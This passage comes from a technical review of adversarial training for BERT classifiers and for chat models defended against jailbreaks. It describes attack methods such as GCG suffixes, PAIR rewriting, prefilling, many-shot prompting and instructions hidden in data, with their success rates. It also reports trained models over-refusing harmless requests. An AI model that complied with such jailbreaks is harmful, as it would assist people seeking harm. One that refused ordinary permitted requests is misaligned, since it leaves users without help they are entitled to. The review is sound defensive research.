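The effect also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On IMDB, PGD-AT cut the A2T attack's success rate from 59.5 to 43.0 per cent, but raised that of TextFooler, which replaces influential words with near neighbours, from 80.6 to 94.7 per cent. A2T uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding to choose which word to replace. PGD follows the same gradient, which may be why PGD-AT helped against A2T in particular.

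Embedding-space training was much faster than word-swap training. Four passes through IMDB took 79 minutes with ordinary training, 158 with PGD-AT and 1,600 with A2T.

### What the neuron analysis found

Altinisik and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy gain came from a better grasp of language or from memorising the training data. They looked for individual neurons that respond to one part of speech. For each part of speech, they picked the five neurons most associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most strongly, and counted how many of those words belonged to that part of speech.

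After PGD-AT, the share for adjectives rose from 2 of 15 words to 6 of 10, and for third-person singular verbs from 4 of 10 to 9 of 10. The paper presents this as evidence of more "focused" neurons and as the reason for the better accuracy. But the share for past-tense verbs fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5, and for adverbs from 9 of 10 to 6 of 10. These lists are too short to provide strong evidence.

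In a second test, they trained a linear model on only the ten top-ranked neurons. It scored 34.2 per cent with neurons from ordinary BERT, 35.3 with PGD-AT and 38.6 with LDS. If focused neurons explained the accuracy gain, LDS should have been the most accurate classifier, yet on IMDB it did worse than ordinary BERT. The analysis also used different models from the accuracy tests. Because sentiment is hard to assign to single words, they fine-tuned BERT again to label parts of speech, so the analysis shows at best how adversarial training changes a part-of-speech tagger.

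### Larger budgets and more steps

*Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), found a much larger robustness gain from the same kind of training. They tested ten existing defences for BERT, and a new one of their own, on IMDB and on AGNEWS, a set of news items in four categories. They gave every attacker the same limits, including at most 50 candidate substitutes per word and a minimum similarity in meaning to the original text.

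On IMDB, ordinary BERT scored 10.3 per cent accuracy under the TextFooler attack. PGD training raised this to 26.0 per cent and FreeLB to 29.4 per cent, and both methods raised clean accuracy by about one point. The AGNEWS experiments also varied the perturbation budget, measured by the Euclidean norm over the whole text. Ordinary BERT scored 94.5 per cent there on clean texts and 19.1 per cent under TextFooler.

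| Budget ε | PGD, clean | PGD, attacked | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

Removing the limit altogether gave the same results as ε = 1. The number of steps then limits the size of the perturbation, since every step has the same length. Li, Xu and colleagues' new defence, FreeLB++, is FreeLB without the limit. Under TextFooler, it reached 51.5 per cent on AGNEWS with 30 steps and 45.3 per cent on IMDB with 10. However, it scored lower than the original FreeLB on AGNEWS under BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a language model (41.8 against 43.9 per cent).

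The budget probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2022 comparison. A budget of 0.01 barely improved PGD's robustness, and PGD-AT used only 0.003. The size of the improvement over FreeLB is less certain because the starting point may have been unusually weak. Li, Xu and colleagues describe 0.01 as a usual budget, but Zhu and colleagues used 0.15 to 0.6 on their main tasks.

Raising FreeLB's budget from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by almost ten points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods, while robustness peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB. If the gains in clean accuracy came from greater robustness, both should have peaked at the same number of steps.

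Longer texts also proved easier to attack. Ordinary BERT was less robust on IMDB, where texts average 208 words, than on AGNEWS, where they average 44. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of possible substitutions. The attacker could change a smaller share of the words on IMDB (at most 10 per cent, against 30 per cent on AGNEWS) but more words in total, about 21 against 13 for a text of average length. Each model was trained and tested on texts of similar length, so the comparison doesn't measure generalisation to longer inputs.

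### On and off the data manifold

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) later tried to explain why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy in image models but not in BERT. Their explanation in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* is based on the data manifold, the region of a layer's vector space that real inputs occupy. A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Two numbers locate a point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is two, but the room has three dimensions, and almost any push moves the point off the sheet.

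In their account, a perturbation that leaves the manifold moves the input into a region the training data never reached, and training on it improves robustness. Training on a perturbation that stays on the manifold improves accuracy, because the perturbed input resembles another real input and so works like extra data. Liu and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that embedding perturbations might tend to stay on the manifold. A vector can be on the manifold, meaning in the region that texts occupy, without matching any particular text.

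The new step was to measure this layer by layer. The method they used to estimate intrinsic dimension compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If μ is the larger distance divided by the smaller, then for data of intrinsic dimension I it has the density

f(μ) = I·μ^−(I+1), for μ ≥ 1

The median of this distribution is 2^(1/I), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.04 for twenty, so in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The researchers then divided I by the number of coordinates in the layer. A low value means that the data fill few of the available directions, so a perturbation is more likely to leave the manifold.

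They also measured how far attacked inputs strayed from normal ones by projecting each onto the main directions in which normal inputs vary and taking the length of the remainder. In BERT and RoBERTa, relative intrinsic dimension fell with depth and the remainder grew. The trend was mostly reversed in three image models and three decoder models, which generate text. On this account, shifting BERT's token embeddings mainly produces on-manifold examples, which help accuracy, while attacking its last layer produces off-manifold ones, which help robustness.

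The method, SMAAT, therefore attacks the layer with the lowest relative intrinsic dimension. For BERT and RoBERTa this is the last layer, where a single vector summarises the text. SMAAT freezes everything below it and retrains only the final classifier while PGD shifts the summary vector. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy, followed by its average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks. YELP is a set of business reviews.

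| Training | AGNEWS | IMDB | YELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 / 34.2 | 92.2 / 8.7 | 97.0 / 8.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 47.1 | 93.2 / 32.6 | 95.6 / 10.6 |
| SMAAT | 94.6 / 73.5 | 92.2 / 67.4 | 97.0 / 75.9 |

The search adds almost no computation because its gradients pass through only one small layer. Altinisik and colleagues reported in 2024 that SMAAT trains about three times as fast as standard adversarial training and needs 25 to 33 per cent of the GPU time. The abstract of the 2025 conference paper on SMAAT, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, instead gives a 25 to 33 per cent reduction in GPU time, which is a much smaller saving. The threefold speed-up fits the 2024 figure.

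### How well the manifold account holds up

When Altinisik and colleagues attacked BERT at different depths on YELP, robustness rose with the depth of the attacked layer, which fits the account. As the account predicts, attacking the last layer did not help an image transformer or the decoder model LLaMA-2-7B.

A test on a document retriever showed the same pattern. FreeLB++, which shifts the embeddings, raised the rate of finding the right passage in the top ten from 36.4 to 39.6 per cent, while SMAAT lowered it to 34.9. When an attacker planted 50 misleading passages, SMAAT kept them out of the top ten for 85.7 per cent of queries, compared with 51.7 for FreeLB++ and 26.1 for ordinary training.

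The evidence for the account's claim about accuracy is weaker. Clean accuracy stayed about the same whichever layer the attack targeted, although attacking early layers should have given an advantage. With both BERT and RoBERTa, FreeLB++ had the best clean accuracy on AGNEWS and IMDB but reduced it on YELP.

The measurements also have a problem. For BERT, they follow the vector of one special token, which starts out the same for every text and collects information about the other words layer by layer. An edit elsewhere in the text therefore takes several layers to affect this vector. Altinisik and colleagues use this delay to explain irregularities in the image and decoder models, but it would also make attacked inputs in BERT stray further with depth, whatever the intrinsic dimension. The attacks also differed between model types, with word swaps for BERT, pixel changes for image models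 and optimised suffixes for decoders, so the differences between architectures are partly due to the attacks used.

SMAAT's very large robustness gains also need careful interpretation. SMAAT retrains only the classifier and freezes the rest of the network, so a word swap moves the summary vector exactly as far as before. The retrained classifier may draw a better boundary between the classes. It may also give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that attacks such as TextFooler, which follow small drops in the model's score, can't identify which swaps are making progress. Li, Xu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in SAFER, a defence that combines predictions on many altered copies of a text. It scored 31.8 per cent under TextFooler when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6 per cent when it took a majority vote.

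AdvGLUE is a partial check because its adversarial texts are fixed, so the attacker has no model scores to guide a search. On it, SMAAT raised BERT from 39.5 to 45.1 per cent and RoBERTa from 27.5 to 39.6, while FreeLB++ reached 42.5 and 37.1 respectively. These gains are much smaller than the 39 to 68 points in the table above. The tasks differ, so the gap isn't proof that SMAAT mainly obstructs the search, but it does make the smaller gains a safer estimate of how well the method works against arbitrary text.

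### Adversarial search or ordinary regularisation

Regularisation changes training so that a model fits its training examples less closely and does better on new ones. Jiang and colleagues present SMART as a way to prevent overfitting, and Wang and colleagues describe their shifts of the output embeddings the same way. The larger gains on small datasets are consistent with this description, because overfitting is worst there.

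SMART's second component, which keeps the model's outputs from changing too fast, is a useful comparison because it involves no adversary. On RTE, ordinary BERT scored 63.5, this component alone 70.8, the adversarial penalty alone 71.2, and both together 71.2. RTE's development set has 277 examples, so the difference between 70.8 and 71.2 is about one example, which suggests that the gain on RTE did not depend on the adversary. On the much larger MNLI, the adversarial penalty helped more, raising the baseline of 84.5 to 85.4, compared with 84.8 for the non-adversarial component. Multi-task training without any perturbation raised RTE further, to 79.1.

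A small calculation shows why random noise might work as well as a search. In 2022, Altinisik and colleagues worked out the LDS penalty for a model with a single weight, y = θx. With a fixed shift δ, the best weight becomes

θ = Σxy / Σ(x² + δ²)

In a linear model with d inputs and weight vector θ, the worst shift of length ε changes the output by ε‖θ‖, so the squared penalty is ε²‖θ‖². A shift of the same length in a random direction gives an average penalty of ε²‖θ‖²/d. Both amount to ridge regression, a standard regularisation method that shrinks weights towards zero, and multiplying the random penalty by d makes them equal. In a deep network this holds only roughly, when the perturbation budget is small and the output is a single score. SMART and ALUM use tiny budgets and may well be close to that case. With larger budgets or several possible answers, it can matter whether the shift is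 in the worst direction or a random one.

Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, tested random perturbations on pretrained language models. Their method R3F keeps a penalty like SMART's but doesn't search for an adversarial perturbation. According to *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), R3F adds Gaussian noise to the token embeddings instead. Aghajanyan and colleagues report that their methods outperform both SMART and FreeLB with less computation. They attribute the gain to preserving the general-purpose representations from pretraining, which ordinary fine-tuning degrades.

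Other evidence suggests that searching for damaging shifts helps more than adding random noise. Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial shifts beat random ones for their older text classifiers, and noise produced only part of the gain in Li, Wu and Zhao's bug-detection test. Zhu and colleagues' dropout results also support the search. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score on the grammar task CoLA from 67.57 to 69.31 when dropout left a different random part of the network active at each search step, and to 71.12 when the same part stayed active throughout. Keeping the same part active lets the search find more damaging shifts, but it also makes the weight updates less noisy, which could itself improve the score.

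Searching for adversarial perturbations probably adds some accuracy on some tasks, while a good part of the gain comes from ordinary regularisation. The case that local robustness causes the gain is weaker. In the same study by Zhu and colleagues, PGD training left the CoLA model far less stable in embedding space than ordinary fine-tuning did, yet its score rose from 69.91 to 70.84. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, FreeLB reduced the median worst-case increase in loss by almost two-thirds, but the score fell from 91.67 to 91.17. In the 2022 comparison on IMDB, PGD-AT was the most accurate version of BERT and one of the easiest to attack. That comparison did not include a version trained with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depended on using adversarial perturbations.

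## Results on chat models under attack

An attacker of a chat model looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, rather than trying to flip a fixed label. Adversarial training teaches the model to keep refusing. Since 2024, researchers have done much of this training with shifted embeddings. This method protects models against many text attacks that were not used in training, but other attacks still work, and the trained models often refuse harmless requests too.

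### Why researchers returned to embeddings

R2D2, an earlier training method for chat models by Mazeika and colleagues, searches over real text, which can take a lot of computation. It uses GCG, which improves an adversarial suffix by trying token swaps. Each GCG step runs the model on about 500 candidate suffixes, and R2D2 takes five steps per example, for a total of 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes.

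*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, replaces this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which take ten forward and ten backward passes. A weight update of Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, which also used batches four times as large. The researchers report a 299-fold reduction in computation over the whole of training. Their counts of passes give this figure for their method CAPO and about 700 for their other method, CAT.

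### How CAT and CAPO work

In CAT (continuous adversarial training), each adversarial example combines a harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful reply z. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The search looks for the shift δ that makes the harmful reply most likely. CAT then adjusts the weights to minimise

−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(z | x + δ) − log p(b | a)

The term with y makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the term with z makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term is ordinary training on a harmless request a and its answer b, with seven such pairs for every harmful request. Without these pairs, a model can learn to refuse everything. CAT also nearly switches off the two adversarial terms once they pass a cut-off, because models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed the z term very far.

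Xhonneux and colleagues give the per-token budget as 5 to 10 per cent of the average embedding size, though their appendix lists 30 per cent for CAT on the two smallest models.

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) needs no harmless data. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, p₀, which sees the request without the shift:

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(z | x + δ) / p₀(z | x)]

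The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the value used for Gemma, it is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of refusal over compliance under attack are e² (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss rises again above h = 2, which limits how far training can push the model towards refusal.

### Attack success before and after training

The table gives attack success rates on the first 40 test requests of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

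| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
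| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 64 |

The training contained no adversarial text, yet it reduced GCG's success rate by at least 20 points in every row. Protection against PAIR was much less reliable. CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO protected both models far better, but the Mistral model trained with it also refused about a third of the harmless requests.

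CAPO's gains depended on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's loss without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini. Perturbations found in a single search step lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, more than those found in ten steps. The researchers did not test random noise of the same size, so their experiments don't show whether the perturbations had to be adversarial.

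The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they tested only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The correlation supports a link between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to suffix attacks, but with so few points it can't establish the link for other models or attacks.

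### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. The 40 harmless requests in the table are easy ones, such as "Tell me a story". Zephyr, a relative of Mistral, answered 97.5 per cent of them after CAT and 42.5 per cent after R2D2. But in *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested the released CAT version of Zephyr on XSTest, a harder set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal. The CAT version answered 50.8 per cent of these, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original model.

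Multiple-choice benchmarks largely fail to measure the increase in refusals of harmless questions, because researchers usually run them without the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), and a model may refuse only when the template is present. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, CAT lowered Phi-3-mini's score only from 69.4 to 67.3. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. The CAT versions of the other models refused between 5 and 20.

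Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang had a language model compare the answers of six chat models with those of an older reference model. Mistral won 91 per cent of comparisons before CAT and 16 per cent afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B, the least affected, fell from 91 to 77 per cent.

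The trained models may also have learned to react to phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, and the R2D2 model, refused both harmful and harmless requests that began "Tell me" but accepted the same requests when they began "Could you please". In a systematic test with politely worded harmful requests, however, CAT reduced the success rate from 42.5 to 15 per cent on Mistral and from 52.5 to 0 per cent on Zephyr. On Gemma, CAPO raised it from 5 to 10 per cent.

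### Attacking hidden layers as well

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, adds attacks on hidden layers to embedding-space training. Like CAT's, the attack is targeted, so it searches for perturbations that make a particular harmful reply likely. It shifts the hidden vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at the same time. An earlier, untargeted form of the method, developed to protect against unforeseen failures, worked about as well as the targeted form against some attacks and much worse against others.

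The researchers compared the original Llama-3-8B with a version given ordinary refusal training and a version given the full method. These are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a compliant reply for the model to continue, and in the many-shot attack, the attacker puts many examples of compliance before the request.

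| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against three of these attacks. The adversarial part was clearly needed only against PAIR, because refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to that attack. The Llama-3 experiment doesn't include embedding attacks on their own, so it can't separate their effect from that of the hidden-layer attacks. The Llama-2 experiment did include them, and the full method was more robust on average than training with embedding attacks alone, for about the same compute.

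The full method lowered the MMLU score from 63.8 to 61.3 and left compliance with harmless requests almost unchanged at 99.8 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the trained Llama-3. They also estimate that their automatic judge sometimes counted more false successes than real ones, so the true success rates may be lower than those in the table.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. When Dékány and colleagues trained Llama-3 with the public code, at least one of their seven attacks succeeded on 67.5 per cent of requests, compared with 40 per cent for the released model. Increasing robustness noticeably reduced compliance and test scores, which made the method hard to tune.

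Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, see a weakness in the fixed harmful replies. If every attack during training aims at the same kind of compliant answer, the model is trained against only one way of failing, whereas real jailbreaks also use role play, program code or other languages. Their method learns several directions at once to add to an early layer, choosing ones that differ from one another and cause large changes in a later layer. It then trains the model to refuse under all of them. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

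Hidden-layer training may also come to require less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains small low-rank edits instead of the whole model and computes the attack on a pruned copy. Its experiments cover only language models used as classifiers, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

### Combining rewritten requests with embedding shifts

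The PAIR results suggest why training on embedding shifts alone isn't enough. A rewritten request can use different words in a different order, which puts it much further from the original than any small embedding shift can reach. *MixAT* therefore has a language model rewrite harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for an embedding shift around the rewritten text. Half the batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals.

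Dékány and colleagues tested each model with seven kinds of attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. LAT is the hidden-layer method, retrained with its public code.

| Model | Undefended | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 / 98.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 97.5 / 93.2 | 15.0 / 74.0 |
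| Llama-3 8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 67.5 / 84.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 75.0 / 78.8 | 15.0 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | not tested | 7.5 / 47.2 |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its own evaluation, mainly because of attacks that rewrite the request. On Llama-3, PAIR succeeded on 67.5 per cent of requests before CAT and 70 per cent afterwards, while GCG's success rate fell from 47.5 to 7.5 per cent. Training on rewritten requests without embedding shifts reduced PAIR's success rate to 22.5 per cent, but GCG still succeeded on 52.5 per cent of requests. MixAT reduced PAIR's rate to 2.5 per cent and GCG's to 22.5 per cent.

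Putting the shift around the rewritten text also worked better than using the two attacks in separate batches. On Llama-3, it left 25 per cent of the 40 requests broken instead of 37.5 per cent, a difference of five requests. The attacks also need updating as the model trains. When the researchers computed them all in advance on the original Llama-3, the share of broken requests rose to 52.5 per cent.

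MixAT used less compute than CAT. A training run on Zephyr cost an estimated $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples made MixAT models more robust but raised the cost to about $80. MixAT still made models less useful. On Llama-3 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, models trained with MixAT answered fewer of XSTest's harmless requests than those trained with CAT.

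### A theory of why embedding shifts protect against text attacks

CAT never trains on adversarial text, yet it succeeds against adversarial suffixes. Fu and Wang offer the first mathematical explanation, using a task simple enough to solve. Each prompt contains N worked examples, each a vector xᵢ with its answer yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new vector x_q without its answer. The hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples (in-context learning).

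The model multiplies every input vector by an embedding matrix W, then applies a single attention layer without the softmax. During training, an adversary shifts each embedded example by at most ε. At test time, a different adversary shifts each of the last M examples by at most ρ before embedding. The test-time attack represents an adversarial suffix, and the question is whether training against the training attack helps defend against it.

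The worst-case training loss is too hard to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it instead. They derive the resulting predictor and then bound its error under the suffix attack:

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The O(·) notation omits constant factors. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. If the singular values stay fixed, a larger training budget ε lowers the bound. Fu and Wang use this to explain why CAT works.

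The one-dimensional case makes the mechanism easier to see. If the inputs have variance 1, the embedding multiplies by 1 and there are many examples, their predictor becomes

prediction ≈ w·x_q / (1 + ε²)

With ε = 1, this halves both the prediction and the effect of any shift in the examples. Like the ridge regression that explained some of the gains on classifiers, it shrinks the model's response to its input. As ε grows, the prediction approaches zero regardless of the examples, so the attacker can't change the answer, but the answer is also useless. The resemblance to over-refusal is only an analogy, but it suggests that the same mechanism might produce both the robustness and the loss of usefulness.

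The theorem doesn't fully support Fu and Wang's conclusion that it "clearly explains" CAT. A falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error falls, and the O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows. The bound also uses the trained matrix's singular values, which can depend on ε. If training doubled all of them when ε doubled, the bound would stay the same. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this kind of rescaling. The proof also requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input, and it models the suffix attack as small continuous changes to numbers, while a real attacker can freely choose whole tokens.

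### Testing the role of the embedding matrix

The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added the penalty β·Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)² to CAT, where σ̄ is the average singular value, and called the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six attacks. The table gives the win rate against the reference model, followed by the success rates of GCG and PAIR.

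| Model | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 36.7 / 12.6 / 7.8 | 65.1 / 16.4 / 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8 / 7.4 / 12.2 | 29.1 / 7.6 / 16.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 67.5 / 23.6 / 13.4 | 65.8 / 15.6 / 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 45.7 / 3.4 / 5.0 | 29.7 / 2.4 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1 / 20.6 / 15.2 | 74.1 / 16.8 / 13.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 4.4 | 40.4 / 16.0 / 3.6 |

ER-CAT did not improve both usefulness and resistance to these two attacks on any model. The trade-off was favourable on Vicuna, where the win rate was much higher and robustness somewhat lower. It was poor on Llama-3.1, where the win rate fell by 16 points and robustness to each attack improved by about one point.

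ER-CAT also differs from CAT in both the added penalty and the weight of the adversarial loss, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness on Vicuna and Mistral. Varying the penalty's strength β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. The experiments don't include a run of CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty, which would be needed to test the theory.

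### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages its loss over the training examples, so a few requests on which the attack still works may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with the worst weighted average that stays close to equal weights. They measure closeness by the KL divergence and allow it to reach at most r. Apart from a small stabilising constant, the new loss is

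min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + λ log E[exp(L/λ)] ]

where L is the adversarial loss on one example. Each example then counts in proportion to exp(L/λ). With losses of 1 and 3, the harder example gets 88 per cent of the weight at λ = 1 and 55 per cent at λ = 10. Their method, WARDEN, either learns λ along with the model or solves for it at every step. The search for embedding shifts stays the same.

WARDEN reduced attack success most where the rate was high after the original training. On Mistral, it lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent for CAPO and from 10.0 to 5.6 per cent for CAT. On Zephyr, it lowered the rate for CAPO from 22.6 to 12.1 per cent, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 per cent. On Llama-3, one version of WARDEN lowered the rate for CAT from 6.25 per cent to zero, but the model answered only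 65 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 100 per cent with CAT alone.

Some of these gains are no larger than the differences between training runs. Attacks on the released CAT version of Llama-3 succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.25 per cent for the version that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. They tested direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, the attack against which CAT had performed worst. Reweighting the training examples can't add a kind of attack that is missing from them, and the researchers acknowledge that WARDEN offers no guarantee against very different attacks.

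### Stronger and unfamiliar attacks

Most of these evaluations tested generalisation by using text attacks that differed from the training attacks, but fewer used stronger attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack without a budget broke every CAT and CAPO model they tried. An adaptive text attack succeeded on every request to the original Phi-3-mini but on none after the model was trained with CAT or CAPO. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. When Dékány and colleagues sampled ten replies per prompt from a MixAT model, more random sampling hardly changed the average attack success rate but made at least one harmful reply more likely.

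A still harder test is to train an attacker against the finished defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) does this for two related defences, which teach a model to react to a disguised prompt as it would to the plain one. The attacks hid instructions in data the model had to process. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time when the defence matched the model's outputs and 29.6 per cent when it matched hidden activations. The trained attacker reversed the order, succeeding 57.4 per cent of the time against output matching and 37.0 per cent against activation matching. The attack suites for CAT, MixAT and WARDEN included no attacker trained in this way, so the low success rates reported for those defences may not hold against one.

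*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on unfamiliar attacks. It distinguishes two sources of error: training may fail to find the worst embedding shift around a given request, or the training requests may cover too little of what people can write. Embedding search addresses only the first, so models remain vulnerable to harmful requests written in the past tense or in another language.

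They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to find natural prompts missing from the training data. They fixed a harmful reply and had the model write prompts that might precede it, a method called inpainting. Their defence, DAT, applies CAT's embedding search to 1,600 such prompts. Both DAT and their version of CAT limit the embedding shift only by the number of search steps, so neither has a fixed perturbation budget. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests. The random attack tries many randomly altered copies of each request.

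| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Inpainted prompts, no embedding search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

In MixAT's own evaluation, at least one attack succeeded on only 15 per cent of requests to Llama-3 trained with MixAT and GCG examples. A single new attack raised that figure to 77 per cent. DAT's advantage comes partly from training on inpainted prompts, which the other models didn't do. All the adversarially trained models also answered fewer harmless requests, scoring between 44 and 46 per cent on XSTest, compared with 66 for the original model and 54 for the one trained without embedding search.

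The model trained on inpainted prompts alone resisted inpainting better than DAT did, but random alterations still succeeded on 88 per cent of requests. Adding the embedding search reduced this to zero, which is the most direct evidence of what the search contributes. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues raised the number of inpainted prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, and the success rate of inpainting fell from 54 to 22 per cent. These results suggest that embedding perturbations make refusal stable around the kinds of request in the training data, but that new kinds of request need new data.

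## Mathematical arguments about robustness and length

Adversarial training on short inputs can't rule out a model that breaks down beyond the training lengths, even with unlimited data. If a model fails on longer inputs because its attention becomes diluted, robustness may still help, but only up to a limit and only if the model becomes robust in a particular way.

### Two counterexamples

Let f be a model that is correct at every length and robust to embedding shifts of size up to ε. Let h be a model that equals f on inputs of up to N tokens, the longest training length, and returns a constant, say 0, on longer ones. Shifting the embeddings doesn't change the number of tokens, so h(x + δ) = f(x + δ) for every input x of at most N tokens. The two models therefore have the same adversarial training loss, however much data there is, so the loss gives no reason to choose f over h.

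Ahuja and Mansouri use nearly the same construction, with f + c in place of the constant, to show that fitting the training lengths perfectly doesn't guarantee length generalisation in very flexible models. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a broader version, in which a learned model that is clearly wrong on even one longer input fails on the distribution that always produces that input.

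The existence of h doesn't mean that training would find it. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge this, and they prove length generalisation for some restricted architectures. One example is a model that computes a vector for each token, adds the vectors and applies one simple layer to the sum. If the true function has the same form and the training data are varied enough, every such model that fits the short sequences perfectly is also correct on the long ones. Ordinary training is enough in that case, so the theorem doesn't show any further benefit from adversarial training.

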